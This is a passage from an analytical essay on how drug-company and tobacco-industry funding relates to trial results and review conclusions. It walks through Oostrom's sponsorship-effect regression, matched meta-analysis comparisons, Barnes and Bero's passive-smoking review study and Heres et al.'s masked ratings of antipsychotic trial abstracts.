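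The method is easiest to follow for drugs tested against placebo. For antidepressants, efficacy is the share of patients who respond, meaning that their depression score falls by at least half. In trials that involved paroxetine's manufacturer, 47% of patients on the drug responded and 31% of those on placebo did, a difference of 16 percentage points. In trials that didn't involve the manufacturer, 25% responded on paroxetine and 23% on placebo, a difference of 2 points. Subtracting 2 from 16 gives a sponsorship effect of 14 points, a calculation economists call a difference in differences. The table gives the same calculation for all five antidepressants that allow it, using Oostrom's unrounded figures for the last column.

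| Drug against placebo | Advantage when sponsored (arms) | Advantage when not sponsored (arms) | Sponsorship effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paroxetine | 16.0 points (29) | 2.4 points (1) | 13.7 points |
| Trazodone | 30.0 (6) | 21.5 (1) | 8.5 |
| Citalopram | 16.0 (4) | 9.5 (1) | 6.5 |
| Sertraline | 9.9 (11) | 4.2 (2) | 5.7 |
| Amitriptyline | 28.6 (1) | 32.5 (3) | −3.9 |

The paroxetine figure is weak evidence because it compares 29 sponsored arms with a single unsponsored one. The placebo group in the unsponsored trial also responded less than those in the sponsored trials, so its patients may have been harder to treat. The main evidence for a sponsorship effect is the pattern across many pairs. Among comparisons of two active drugs, the effect was positive for 18 of 25 antidepressant pairs and 9 of 12 antipsychotic pairs.

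To combine all of this, Oostrom estimated a regression:

yᵢⱼ = α + β·Sponsorᵢⱼ + γ·Xᵢⱼ + G(d,p) + εᵢⱼ

yᵢⱼ is the efficacy of arm i in trial j, relative to the placebo arm or, if there was none, to the least effective arm. Sponsorᵢⱼ is 1 if the arm is sponsored and 0 otherwise, so β is the sponsorship effect. X stands for the rating scale and the period of publication, α is a constant, and ε is the unexplained remainder.

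The term G(d,p) is a fixed effect for each drug d in each pair of drugs p. It gives paroxetine, for example, one baseline against placebo and another against fluoxetine, so the regression never compares a trial against placebo with a trial against a strong competing drug. A pair therefore helps to estimate β only if a drug's sponsorship varies between trials of that pair. There were 348 trials with such variation, containing 778 arms.

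Oostrom found a sponsorship effect of 0.17 standard deviations (95% interval roughly 0.07 to 0.27), about half the average arm's advantage of 0.35 over its comparison arm. These are standard deviations across trial arms, not across patients, so they are not comparable with the effect sizes that drug trials usually report. On average, 24% of arms were significantly better than their comparison arm, and sponsorship raised that likelihood by 10 percentage points.

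Without any fixed effects, the gap between sponsored and other arms in Oostrom's data was 0.38, more than twice the 0.17 she found with them. Part of that difference is an artifact, because placebo arms never have a sponsor and seldom do well. But Oostrom also found evidence for two explanations that the pooled reviews left open: companies fund trials of more effective drugs, and they test a given drug against weaker rivals. So companies do seem to pick winners, at least in psychiatry, though Lexchin and colleagues doubted it, and critics were right about weak comparators.

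The sponsorship effect was larger in pairs where every trial had industry funding, at 0.25 on a base of 0.30. In pairs that also had at least one trial without industry funding, it was 0.16 on a base of 0.41. We would expect this if companies favor their own drugs. When two companies each test their drug against the other's, their biases run in opposite directions, so the gap between their results includes both. A trial involving neither company lacks this source of bias, so the gap between its results and those of a company's trial includes only one company's bias. However, the estimate of 0.25 is imprecise, and the difference between it and 0.16 could be due to chance.

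### Are the trials otherwise alike?

β measures the causal effect of sponsorship, rather than an association, only if trials of the same drug in the same pair are equivalent tests of its efficacy, whoever pays for them. This is Oostrom's identifying assumption. The fixed effects do not guarantee it, because a company might enroll patients who respond better or use a more favorable dose.

Timing could also bias the comparison. Companies run most trials of a drug before approval, and regulators approve drugs that did well. Some of those drugs did well partly by luck, so their results will tend to worsen in later trials (regression to the mean). If outsiders run more of the later trials, the company's trials will look better even though nobody did anything wrong. Within a pair, sponsored trials came about four years earlier on average.

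Oostrom checked these possibilities by changing the regression in several ways.

| Version of the analysis | Sponsorship effect |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.171 |
| Controlling for the order of trials within a pair | 0.160 |
| Controlling for years since the drug's approval | 0.135 |
| Only trials published after approval | 0.145 |
| Controlling for trial and patient characteristics | 0.163 |
| Comparing only arms with similar dose, age, sex and severity | 0.194 |
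| Ignoring sponsorship based only on declared conflicts | 0.147 |
| Giving larger arms more weight | 0.100 |
| Leaving out trials before 1991 | 0.100 |

The effect stays positive and statistically significant throughout. Timing explains at most about a fifth of it, and the measured features of the trials explain very little. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pair differed in timing and slightly in patient age, but were similar in size, length, dose, severity and dropout. The effect shrinks most when trials are weighted by enrollment or when the oldest trials are left out, so it seems to be concentrated in smaller and older studies.

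These checks are good but cannot establish that the assumption holds. Many trial reports omit characteristics that Oostrom needed. The share of women is missing for 45% of arms and the dose for 23%. She filled the gaps with averages, which makes the controls weaker than they look. She also predicted each arm's efficacy from its measured characteristics and found that sponsors' choices of design and patients accounted for 4% of the sponsorship effect. But the interval around that estimate runs from −38% to 45%, so these choices could explain almost half of the effect. She also could not measure how closely doctors monitored patients, what other illnesses they had or how willing they were to take their pills.

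If money causes the sponsorship effect, the effect should be larger for drugs that can earn more. Oostrom found some evidence that it is larger for drugs with more prescriptions in the years after approval. The association is borderline significant (p = 0.057), and it could also arise because favorable trial results lead doctors to prescribe more.

### Unpublished trials and pre-registration

Oostrom attributes most of the sponsorship effect to publication bias. She had results from 77 unpublished trials, which the meta-analysts had obtained from regulators, companies and registries. Among sponsored arms, those that were one standard deviation more effective were about 15 percentage points more likely to come from a published trial. Among the other arms the figure was 3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Dickersin's team had seen no such difference at their one research center.

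How much of the sponsorship effect this explains depends on how many trials are still missing from the data. Adding one copy of each of the 77 unpublished trials reduced the effect by 20%. Oostrom used ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public register of trials, to estimate how many more were missing. She found 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, and her data contained results for only 23% of them.

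Oostrom then assumed that the missing trials resemble the unpublished ones she had. If each unpublished trial in her data represents four, the sponsorship effect falls by about 50%. If researchers ran four trials for every one in her data, published or not, the effect falls by about 90%. The 90% figure requires counting each of the 77 unpublished trials 19 times, and she describes the calculation as back-of-the-envelope. Registered trials can also lack results for mundane reasons, such as enrolling too few patients. The direct evidence supports publication bias explaining 20% of the effect, and the true share seems likely to be higher, but the claim that it explains most of the effect depends on assumptions about the missing trials.

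If Oostrom is right, every published trial could be honest and well run, and together they would still exaggerate how well the drug works. That would help explain why the standard risk-of-bias tools, which assess trials one at a time, fail to account for the gap in results between sponsors.

It also suggests a remedy, which is to require pre-registration. Researchers enter a trial in a public register, usually with its planned outcomes, before the first patient enrolls. A company can still decline to publish the results, but others can see that they are missing. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began to refuse to publish trials that had not been registered in advance.

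The sponsorship effect was 0.22 among trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 among later ones, a statistically significant difference. Among pre-registered trials from both periods, the effect was roughly zero, compared with 0.19 among the rest. This difference is weaker evidence, significant only at the 10% level, partly because only 12% of the arms came from pre-registered trials.

Both comparisons are consistent with pre-registration working, but other things changed at the same time. A 2007 US law required companies to report trial results, although compliance has been poor and regulators had not fined anyone by the time Oostrom wrote. Year of publication is also an imprecise measure of the policy, because trials typically appeared about four years after registration, so many published just after 2005 had started before the journals' rule. Leaving out trials before 1991 cuts the overall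 effect to 0.10, so some of the contrast between the two periods must come from trials that ended long before anyone proposed the rule.

Registration also does little if nobody enforces the reporting of results. Only about a quarter of the registered trials in Oostrom's sample had reported results. Most antidepressants and antipsychotics in use today were approved before 2005, so doctors still rely on evidence from before then.

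Her design is also limited because it needs someone other than the manufacturer to test the same drug in the same way, which usually happens late in the drug's life. Among the antidepressants that still had no generic version, she found no pair in which sponsorship varied. The method is therefore least able to detect bias in new drugs, whose manufacturers have the most to gain from a favorable trial.

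### Reviews of the same drugs

Companies also pay for meta-analyses, and researchers can match these in the same way. Jørgensen, Hilden and Gøtzsche (2006), in *Cochrane reviews compared with industry supported meta-analyses and other meta-analyses*, paired reviews that compared the same two drugs in the same disease. Each pair had one Cochrane review and one journal review, published within two years of each other and with no authors in common. Of the 1,596 Cochrane reviews they began with, 175 compared two drugs and were otherwise eligible, but only 24 had a match. Of the 24 journal reviews, eight had industry support, seven had non-profit support or none, and nine did not declare their support.

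Seven of the eight industry-supported reviews reached a conclusion about which drug to use, and all seven recommended the new drug without reservations. None of the matching Cochrane reviews did. A sample this small can detect only a nearly total difference, which this was. If sponsorship made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to differ in either direction, and the chance of all seven differing in the same direction would be 2 × (½)⁷, or about 0.016. With five pairs, that chance would be about 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

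The Cochrane and industry-supported reviews estimated similar drug effects on average (p = 0.64). For example, the two reviews of the blood thinner enoxaparin in acute heart disease pooled the same two trials, with 7,081 patients, and both found a benefit over ordinary heparin. The Cochrane reviewers noted that heparin was cheaper and asked for trials with longer follow-up. The industry-supported review cited an economic study reporting that enoxaparin lowers the total cost of care.

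Although the paired reviews agreed on average, some pairs differed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.004). Some of the reviews had included quite different trials. The industry-supported review comparing paroxetine with older antidepressants shared 15 trials with its Cochrane counterpart and added 24 others, mostly from the company's unpublished files. It left out 17 that the Cochrane reviewers had used, and by Jørgensen's count 12 of those clearly met its own inclusion criteria. We therefore can't conclude that sponsorship affected only the recommendations.

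Similar estimates also don't show that the underlying trials are unbiased. Two reviewers who pool mostly the same published trials should get about the same answer, and if companies have withheld unfavorable trials, both answers will be too high. Jørgensen's comparison can detect bias in how reviewers select and interpret trials, while Oostrom's can detect bias in the trials themselves and in which ones get published. This is why she could find a difference in results even though Jørgensen's team, on average, found none.

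Some of the gap in recommendations also comes from disagreement about what a review should consider. Seven of the eight Cochrane reviews listed the new drug's higher price as a problem, and none of the industry-supported ones did. A reviewer who thinks price is a matter for health services, not for a summary of medical evidence, could leave it out in good faith. But six of the eight Cochrane reviews also reported doubts about the trials or their findings, and leaving those out is harder to justify.

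In the other pairs, the journal reviews had non-profit or no support and were about as cautious as their Cochrane counterparts. Only one of these seven journal reviews recommended the new drug without reservations, compared with two of the seven Cochrane reviews. This helps rule out the possibility that Cochrane reviewers are simply more cautious than everyone else, which would mean the comparison showed a difference between publishers rather than funders. However, the raters knew which review was which, and this could have influenced all their judgments. Jørgensen and colleagues were also affiliated with a Cochrane center, a conflict they disclosed.

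A later study by the same group, *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support*, did not use the close matching. In it, 40% of industry-supported meta-analyses recommended the new drug without reservation, compared with 22% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Mixing different drugs and diseases may have obscured a real difference. But that 40% is far below the seven out of seven in the matched study, so the matched study probably overstates how often industry-supported reviews recommend a drug without reservation.

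## Tobacco affiliation and the conclusions of passive-smoking reviews

Jørgensen's team could match reviews because both reviews in each pair compared the same two drugs. Reviews of passive smoking are harder to match because reviewers cover different diseases, include different studies and trust those studies to different degrees. Researchers can't randomly assign people to live with a smoker for twenty years. Much of the evidence instead comes from comparing nonsmokers whose spouses smoke with nonsmokers whose spouses don't, which leaves reviewers a lot of room to disagree.

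In an exchange of letters in 1986, researchers drew different conclusions from the same evidence on passive smoking. P. N. Lee and his colleagues had pooled the published studies and estimated that passive smoking raises a nonsmoker's risk of lung cancer by about 30%. Lee (1986), in *Passive smoking*, nevertheless defended their conclusion that any effect on the major smoking diseases was "at most small, and may not exist at all". Peto and Doll (1986), in *Prof. Peto and Sir Richard Doll reply*, estimated an increase of about 20% to 50% and cited Lee's 30% as consistent with their view. They concluded that passive smoking must be assumed to cause some lung cancers.

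The two sides' pooled estimates agreed, so comparing them would not have revealed that the sides differed over what could be wrong with the studies. Peto and Doll complained that Lee's team had mentioned only biases that would exaggerate the effect, when bias could also understate it. They also objected to using cotinine, a chemical that the body makes from nicotine, to predict the risk, because the smoke from a burning cigarette tip differs from the smoke that a smoker inhales.

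*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California, compared the conclusions of reviews by authors with and without ties to the tobacco industry. Barnes and Bero collected the reviews they could find, recorded each one's conclusion and its authors' industry ties, and used a regression to account for other differences. This design doesn't need matched pairs or a common measure of effect, so it can be used on literatures that are mostly opinion and synthesis.

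### How Barnes and Bero coded the reviews

Barnes and Bero searched two medical databases, Medline and Embase, and a database of symposium proceedings on passive smoking. They found 106 English-language articles from 1980 to 1995 whose purpose was to review the evidence linking passive smoking to one or more health outcomes. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998), very few of these were systematic reviews.

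Two trained assessors independently scored each review's quality using a written protocol, without knowing the study's hypotheses or who had written the reviews. They and one of the study's authors classified the conclusions. An assessor who knew the debate might still have guessed a review author's side from the arguments. But assessors who guessed correctly and disliked the industry would presumably have given its reviews lower scores, and then quality would have been associated with the conclusions. Barnes and Bero found no such association.

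Affiliation was harder to establish, because three quarters of the reviews did not disclose their funding. Barnes and Bero therefore counted a review as affiliated if an author was known to have received tobacco industry funding or taken part in industry-sponsored activities. In the same year, Smith (1998) complained in *Beyond conflict of interest* that medical journals had done an indifferent job of dealing with such conflicts.

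This definition is based on the author and not the article, so an unfunded review by a tobacco company consultant would still count as affiliated. The definition also depends on what the coders happened to know.

### Why "88 times more likely" is wrong

Thirty-nine of the 106 reviews concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and 29 of those 39 had industry-affiliated authors. According to BMJ, 31 reviews had affiliated authors and 75 did not. So 29 of the 31 reviews with affiliated authors reached that conclusion, compared with 10 of the other 75.

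| | Not harmful | Other conclusion | Share "not harmful" | Odds of "not harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated authors | 29 | 2 | 94% | 29 ÷ 2 = 14.5 |
| Other authors | 10 | 65 | 13% | 10 ÷ 65 = 0.15 |
| Affiliated ÷ other | | | **7.0** (risk ratio) | **94** (odds ratio) |

After adjusting for other features of the reviews, Barnes and Bero reported an odds ratio of 88.4, with a 95% interval from 16.4 to 476.5. BMJ restated this as a claim that affiliated authors were 88 times more likely to conclude that passive smoking is not harmful. That is impossible, because 10 of the 75 other reviews (13%) reached this conclusion, so the risk ratio could not have exceeded 7.5 even if all 31 affiliated reviews had reached it too. The actual risk ratio was 7.0.

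In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Bero later made a different version of the mistake, writing that industry funding was about 90 times more likely among reviews that concluded passive smoking was not harmful than among reviews that concluded it was. This reverses the comparison, which changes the risk ratio but not the odds ratio. Of the 39 "not harmful" reviews, 74% had affiliated authors, compared with 2 (3%) of the other 67, so the risk ratio is about 25. She also referred to funding instead of affiliation, although nobody could have established who funded most of the reviews.

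The interval is wide because only two affiliated reviews dissented. For a simple table like this one, the uncertainty in the logarithm of the odds ratio depends on the sum of one divided by each count:

1/29 + 1/2 + 1/10 + 1/65 ≈ 0.03 + 0.50 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.65

The two affiliated reviews that found harm contribute 0.50 of the 0.65 variance, or about three quarters. The standard error, the square root of 0.65, gives an interval from about 19 to 458 for the unadjusted odds ratio, similar to the published one. If one more affiliated review had found harm, the odds ratio would have been 61, and if one fewer had, it would have been 195. The same changes would have moved the risk ratio only to 6.8 or 7.3.

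Odds ratios also tend to be too high when one of the counts is very small. A common correction, which adds half a review to each cell, lowers the 94 to 74. The exact figure of 88 is therefore not very important. The risk ratio is a better summary, and its interval, about 3.9 to 12.6, still indicates a very large difference. The risk ratio is far larger than Cochrane's 1.34 for drug and device studies, although favorable conclusions were too common in those studies for a sevenfold difference to be possible.

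Both intervals assume that the 106 reviews are independent. If a few consultants wrote several of the 31 affiliated reviews, the sample contains fewer separate opinions than reviews, and the intervals are too narrow.

### Quality, peer review and topic

Barnes and Bero used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a conclusion changed with each factor while the other factors stayed fixed. Bero later reported all the estimates.

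| Factor | Odds ratio for "not harmful" | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Industry affiliation | 88.4 | 16.4 to 476.5 |
| Quality score | 1.5 | below 0.1 to 67.5 |
| Not peer reviewed | 1.3 | 0.3 to 5.4 |
| About lung cancer, against other outcomes | 1.6 | 0.2 to 10.3 |
| About heart disease, against other outcomes | 1.6 | 0.2 to 14.7 |
| Year of publication | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.3 |

Affiliation was the only factor clearly associated with the conclusion. This partly surprised Barnes and Bero, who had expected the "not harmful" reviews to be of poorer quality and to appear in proceedings that were not peer reviewed.

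The table does not rule out a strong association between quality and conclusions in either direction, because the interval for quality's odds ratio runs from below 0.1 to 67.5. The interval may be this wide partly because of the scale. If the score ran from 0 to 1, as it did in Barnes and Bero's earlier work, the odds ratio compares the worst possible review with a perfect one. Few of the reviews were systematic, so most probably scored within a small part of that range.

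Comparing the odds ratio before and after adjustment gives better evidence that quality does not explain the gap. The ratio was 94 in the raw counts and 88 after Barnes and Bero controlled for quality, peer review, topic and year. If affiliated authors had reached different conclusions mainly because they wrote worse reviews or wrote about different diseases, the adjustment should have reduced the ratio much more.

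A quality score also cannot capture every reason two careful reviewers might disagree, such as how strong they think an effect must be to count as evidence. Bero's chapter describes how the cigarette company Philip Morris later lobbied for European officials to disregard relative risks below 2. A 30% increase in risk is a relative risk of 1.3, so a reviewer who applied this threshold could dismiss almost all the evidence on lung cancer. If the reviewer had searched thoroughly and reported every study accurately, the review would still lose few marks for quality.

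The year before, Barnes and Bero had looked more directly at quality. *Scientific quality of original research articles on environmental tobacco smoke* compared 68 original studies from symposium proceedings with a random sample of 68 from peer-reviewed journals, all from 1980 to 1994. Again, two assessors scored the articles without knowing who had written them or what the hypotheses were. The symposium articles were of poorer quality (p = 0.027), after controlling for study design, topic, conclusion and acknowledged funding. Quality was not associated with funding or conclusion.

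That agrees with the drug research, where company trials score at least as well as others. But it is a weak test of whether tobacco money lowered quality, because Barnes and Bero grouped articles only by the funding they acknowledged. Many acknowledged none, so some industry studies were probably in the wrong group. The finding about symposiums is more useful, because it gives readers a reason for caution even when an article doesn't disclose its funding.

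### Sponsored symposiums

A symposium is a scientific meeting, and its organizers often publish the talks as a book or a special issue of a journal. These articles look much like ordinary journal articles, and industry representatives cited them as such to regulators and the press. In 1994, Bero and colleagues found reports of 11 symposiums on passive smoking published between 1965 and 1993, none of them peer-reviewed. The tobacco industry or its affiliates had sponsored six of the 11, and the sponsorship of two of those was not disclosed.

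Bero's team compared the 297 articles from these symposiums with a random sample of 100 journal articles on passive smoking.

| | Symposium articles | Journal articles |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, not original research | 41% | 10% |
| Agreed with the industry that tobacco is not harmful | 46% | 20% |
| Assessed effects on health | 22% | 49% |
| Disclosed their funding | 22% | 60% |
| Had industry-affiliated authors | 35% | 6% |

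Affiliated authors in the 1998 study reached the industry's conclusion much more often than others whether or not their reviews had been peer reviewed, as far as so small a sample can show. Many of their reviews came from sponsored symposiums, and organizers invite speakers whose views they like, which could explain the association. But the odds ratio hardly changed when the regression controlled for peer review, which separates most symposium articles from journal articles.

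Controlling for peer review also hides part of what the industry achieved. By paying for meetings, it created a large supply of reviews that might otherwise never have appeared. Barnes and Bero suggested that the industry might be trying to influence opinion by flooding the literature. In their data, the affiliated reviews raised the share of reviews concluding that passive smoking is not harmful from 13% to 37%, which would make the field look far more divided to a reader who simply counted reviews.

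Authors without known ties sometimes agreed with the industry too. Twenty of the 100 journal articles did so, and only six of the 100 had affiliated authors, so at least 14 agreed without a known affiliation. The 1998 study found a similar share, 10 of 75. Some of these authors may have had hidden ties, but honest doubt is a simpler explanation for many, especially in the early years.

### Whether the money came first

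Industrial selection could produce this association even if the industry never changed anyone's mind. Suppose that everyone wrote what they believed, and 39 of the 106 reviews therefore concluded that passive smoking is harmless. If the industry then recruited as consultants the people who wrote 29 of those reviews and two of the remaining ones, Barnes and Bero would have found the same table and odds ratio.

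In *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, Law (1993) reviewed a book by Lee and criticized it for not disclosing that Lee was a consultant to the tobacco industry. Law also wrote that Lee had argued for many years that passive smoking was not a hazard. These facts don't show whether the consultancy influenced Lee's views or his views got him the consultancy. The industry would want to hire a statistician who sincerely thinks the studies are biased toward finding harm, and Lee might have been one.

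Professional training could have the same effect. A scientist who measures how much smoke people inhale will tend to expect a small risk, because the doses are small. Law thought the evidence of lung cancer conclusive, but put the risk at about that of smoking a fifth of a cigarette a day. Someone who compares disease rates may give more weight to the 30%. If the industry prefers to hire people who work from doses, affiliated and unaffiliated authors will differ in method even before the industry pays them. Barnes and Bero did not control for authors' training.

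Dates would help separate these explanations. If authors had published on passive smoking before their first industry contact, a researcher could check whether their conclusions changed afterward. The 1998 study recorded only whether a tie existed. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* (2005) traces a change within a single review that the tobacco industry funded. This case shows that influence can happen, but not how often it did.

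A subtler problem is that the coders' knowledge of the field could have biased how they coded affiliation. They counted authors as affiliated if the authors were "known" to have industry ties, and people who publicly defend an industry draw attention to their ties. A scientist who testified that passive smoking is harmless would be easy to identify, while one who took the same money and found harm might go unnoticed. The coding would then partly depend on the conclusions that affiliation was meant to explain. Bero's work also had funders with a view on tobacco. Her later chapter acknowledges grants from the American Cancer Society and a Californian research program on tobacco-related disease.

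Coding errors of this kind would have to be very common to remove the association. If 10 of the 29 affiliated reviews that found no harm were by authors with no real tie, 19 of 21 affiliated reviews (90%) and 20 of 85 others (24%) would conclude that passive smoking is not harmful, and the risk ratio would still be 3.8. Missed ties would probably make the association look weaker than it is. If five of the 10 unaffiliated "not harmful" reviews had authors with secret industry funding, the corrected risk ratio would be about 13.

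The association therefore seems secure, though its cause still seems uncertain. Later research has found similar patterns. Tobacco in Australia, an online reference work on tobacco control, describes a study of tobacco papers in one toxicology journal. Of the papers with industry-affiliated authors, 76% reached conclusions that served the industry, and none reached an unfavorable one.

### The role of a known answer

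Barnes and Bero's table doesn't show which group was right. It would look the same if passive smoking were harmless, and the question would then be why 65 of the 75 unaffiliated reviews had got it wrong. Those reviewers might have shared a dislike of smoking, or depended on funders who did. Bero writes that public health groups are likely to emphasize harm when they communicate risks.

People read the study as evidence of industry bias because they have other reasons to think passive smoking is harmful. By 1986 the US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences had concluded that it causes disease, and in 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency classified it as a human carcinogen. *The Health Effects of Passive Smoking* (Cao, Yang et al., 2015) collected 16 meta-analyses covering 25 diseases and health problems. The odds ratio for lung cancer was 1.27, close to the 30% increase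 in risk that Lee's team had calculated three decades earlier.

With that knowledge, a reader can say that the 29 affiliated reviews were wrong, at least if they denied any harm, and that the errors were concentrated among authors with industry ties. But a negative conclusion may have been right for some diseases. Cao and colleagues found significantly higher risks for 11 diseases or health problems but no significant association for eight others. Coding each review as "harmful" or "not harmful" hides these differences, although the regression did adjust for whether a review covered lung cancer, heart disease or something else.

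The outside knowledge is useful only if it doesn't share the possible bias of the unaffiliated reviews. The tobacco industry argued that it did, because journals prefer significant findings, so studies showing no harm would be missing from every review and official report. Bero rejects this argument, reporting that about 20% of peer-reviewed articles on passive smoking had nonsignificant findings, and that Misakian and Bero's interviews with investigators showed such studies took about two years longer to appear. This shows that journals published some negative results, but not that they published all of them. A two-year delay would also make the evidence of harm look stronger than it was at any given time, which is presumably why Bero recommends that reviewers look for unpublished data.

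Stronger support comes from Philip Morris's own research, which went against the company's interests. One of its laboratories found that the smoke from a burning cigarette tip was more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. Publication bias in favor of finding harm cannot explain that result, because the company left it unpublished.

Hindsight also makes it easy to judge early reviewers too harshly. The first major studies linking passive smoking to lung cancer appeared in 1981, so a reviewer in 1980 could reasonably have found no proof of harm. That conclusion was much harder to defend by 1995. Yet "not harmful" conclusions did not clearly become rarer even as the evidence grew. With the other factors held fixed, the odds ratio for year of publication was 1.1, which suggests they became slightly more common, though the confidence interval also allows for a decline of up to about 10% a year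 in the odds.

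## Rating conclusions when funders want opposite answers

Barnes and Bero could sort reviews into those that suited the tobacco industry and those that didn't, because every cigarette company wanted passive smoking to be harmless. Drug companies often want opposite answers to the same question. When Eli Lilly pays for a trial of its antipsychotic olanzapine (Zyprexa) against Janssen's risperidone (Risperdal), it hopes olanzapine will do better, while Janssen hopes for the reverse. Labeling both companies' trials "industry-funded" would group together trials whose funders wanted opposite results.

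Grouping all company-funded studies together can hide a large difference. *Relationship between drug company funding and outcomes of clinical psychiatric research* (2006) covers 542 drug outcomes reported in four psychiatric journals. Raters who did not know the sponsors judged 78% of outcomes favorable when the drug's manufacturer had paid for the study, 48% when no company had, and 28% when a competitor had. If manufacturers and competitors had each paid for half of the company-funded outcomes, 53% of those outcomes would have been favorable, and industry money would have seemed to make almost no difference.

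Researchers can avoid this problem by coding what each funder wanted and then counting how often the funder got it:

1. Fix one question that every study in the sample answers, such as which of two drugs works better.
2. Write down which answer each funder would prefer, and why, before reading any conclusions.
3. Remove the names of the funders, authors and products from the texts.
4. Have at least two people independently rate which answer each text favors.
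5. Restore the names and count how often the rated answer matches the preferred one.

Researchers need to record which conclusion each funder would prefer before they read the studies, because almost any conclusion can seem to serve its funder in hindsight. This matters much more when a company could plausibly gain from either answer than when a study compares two competing drugs and Lilly, for example, clearly wants its own to win.

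### Masking and scoring the abstracts

In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) rated trials that compared second-generation antipsychotics, a group of newer drugs for schizophrenia, directly with each other. They found 42 reports of such trials, 32 of them funded at least partly by a company that made one of the drugs. They rated the abstracts of 30 of those 32, because the other two had none.

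Heres and colleagues replaced the drug names in each abstract with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B" and the doses with "x". Drug A was sometimes the sponsor's drug and sometimes the competitor's. A psychiatrist and an internist, who did not know who the sponsors were and had not helped design the evaluation, then scored each abstract on a six-point scale. The table paraphrases the scale, with A standing for the sponsor's drug.

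| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | B is strongly preferred and should be the standard treatment |
| 2 | B is preferred, but A might be promising in some circumstances |
| 3 | About equal, but A is disappointing because B has minor advantages |
| 4 | About equal, but A is successful because of minor advantages |
| 5 | A is preferred, but with a reservation such as cost or the need for more trials |
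| 6 | A is strongly preferred and should be the standard treatment |

Both raters gave the sponsor's drug a 4, 5 or 6 in 27 of the 30 abstracts (90%). Peer review made no visible difference, since 19 of the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts also favored the sponsor's drug.

The scale has no midpoint, so a rater who thinks an abstract reports a tie has to choose between 3 and 4. So the 27 abstracts did not all report a clear winner, and some may have reported only a minor advantage.

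Heres and colleagues measured agreement between the raters with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two raters' kappa was 0.44 for the exact score and 1.0 for whether the abstract favored the sponsor's drug, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Their scores never differed by more than one point. So readers can agree on the direction of a conclusion even when they disagree about its strength, at least in trials that compare two named products.

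A single disagreement between the raters would have lowered the perfect kappa for direction to about 0.8. With 90% of abstracts on one side, two raters who guessed in those proportions would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and kappa measures only agreement beyond that level.

### The sign test

Heres and colleagues did not have the raters score the nine trials without company funding, so they had no independent group to compare with the 30. They instead used a sign test, which counts which side each abstract favors but not how strongly. As with Jørgensen's seven pairs of reviews, the p-value is the chance that fair coin tosses would be at least this lopsided.

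Thirty coin tosses can turn out in 2³⁰ ways, or about 1.07 billion. Exactly 27 heads can occur in 4,060 of those ways, 28 in 435, 29 in 30, and 30 in one. Adding these and doubling the total, to allow for an equally lopsided result against sponsors, gives

2 × (4,060 + 435 + 30 + 1) ÷ 2³⁰ ≈ 0.000008

Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation. Even 21 of 30 would have been significant at the usual 5% level. The sign test needs a reasonable number of studies, though. *Effectiveness of second generation antipsychotics*, a review of trials of the same class of drugs, reports that the findings favored the funder's product in 5 of 6 cases. That share is nearly as high, but with so few cases the p-value is 0.22.

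The coin might also be unfair for an innocent reason, since companies may pick winners, and the sign test can't distinguish this from bias.

### Rival sponsors of the same comparison

For some pairs of drugs, each manufacturer had sponsored its own trials. Newspaper reports of the study give the counts for olanzapine and risperidone, including California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company's Treatments* and Gulf News' *Are drug studies fudged?*

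| Sponsor | Favored olanzapine | Favored risperidone |
|---|---|---|
| Lilly, which makes olanzapine | 5 | 0 |
| Janssen, which makes risperidone | 1 | 3 |

Across all the pairs with rival sponsors, 18 of 21 reports favored their own sponsor's drug, including 10 of the 12 reports on pairs not shown here.

Companies choosing to test better drugs cannot explain this pattern, because Lilly's five reports favoring olanzapine and Janssen's three favoring risperidone can't both be right about which drug works better overall. General enthusiasm for new drugs can't explain it either, because risperidone was the older of the two and Janssen's reports mostly favored it. There are only nine reports, but chance would produce this split only about 5% of the time, since all three reports favoring risperidone come from Janssen in just four of the 84 ways to choose them.

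Comparing reports from rival sponsors also doesn't require a known answer, as Barnes and Bero's study did. The reader only needs to know that two antipsychotics can't each be better than the other, not which one is better. However, we can't tell from the comparison which company's reports are more misleading. Oostrom found a larger sponsorship effect in pairs where every trial had industry funding, which fits the same pattern, though the estimate is imprecise.

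### How a trial can favor its sponsor

According to Psychiatric Times' *Olanzapine Versus Risperidone Rematch*, Lilly's researchers reported in 1996 that the company's drug olanzapine had done better than Janssen's risperidone on some measures in a 28-week trial. Janssen criticized the trial in a press statement the next day, then ran its own. The first eight weeks of Janssen's trial favored risperidone for hallucinations and delusions, and for anxiety and depression.

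Doctors could give 4 to 12 mg of risperidone a day in Lilly's trial, but 2 to 6 mg in Janssen's. Janssen objected that American patients were then taking an average of about 4.7 mg. Lilly replied that its range followed the label approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, and that its patients' typical dose of 7.2 mg was close to the doses in several pivotal trials that had shown risperidone worked.

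Lilly's defense was reasonable at the time. Studies in the mid-1990s found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg and that higher doses caused more movement side effects. Heres and colleagues think these findings were probably not yet available to the people who planned the earliest comparisons. But Janssen's competitors consistently went on using higher doses than Janssen did, which is harder to excuse.

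Two members of Heres's team read the full reports for other features that could have helped the sponsor:

- **Doses.** Some trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, which excluded its most effective dose of 20 mg. Others gave clozapine, another antipsychotic, at average doses below 400 mg, although studies had found 600 mg or more effective in patients whom other drugs had not helped.
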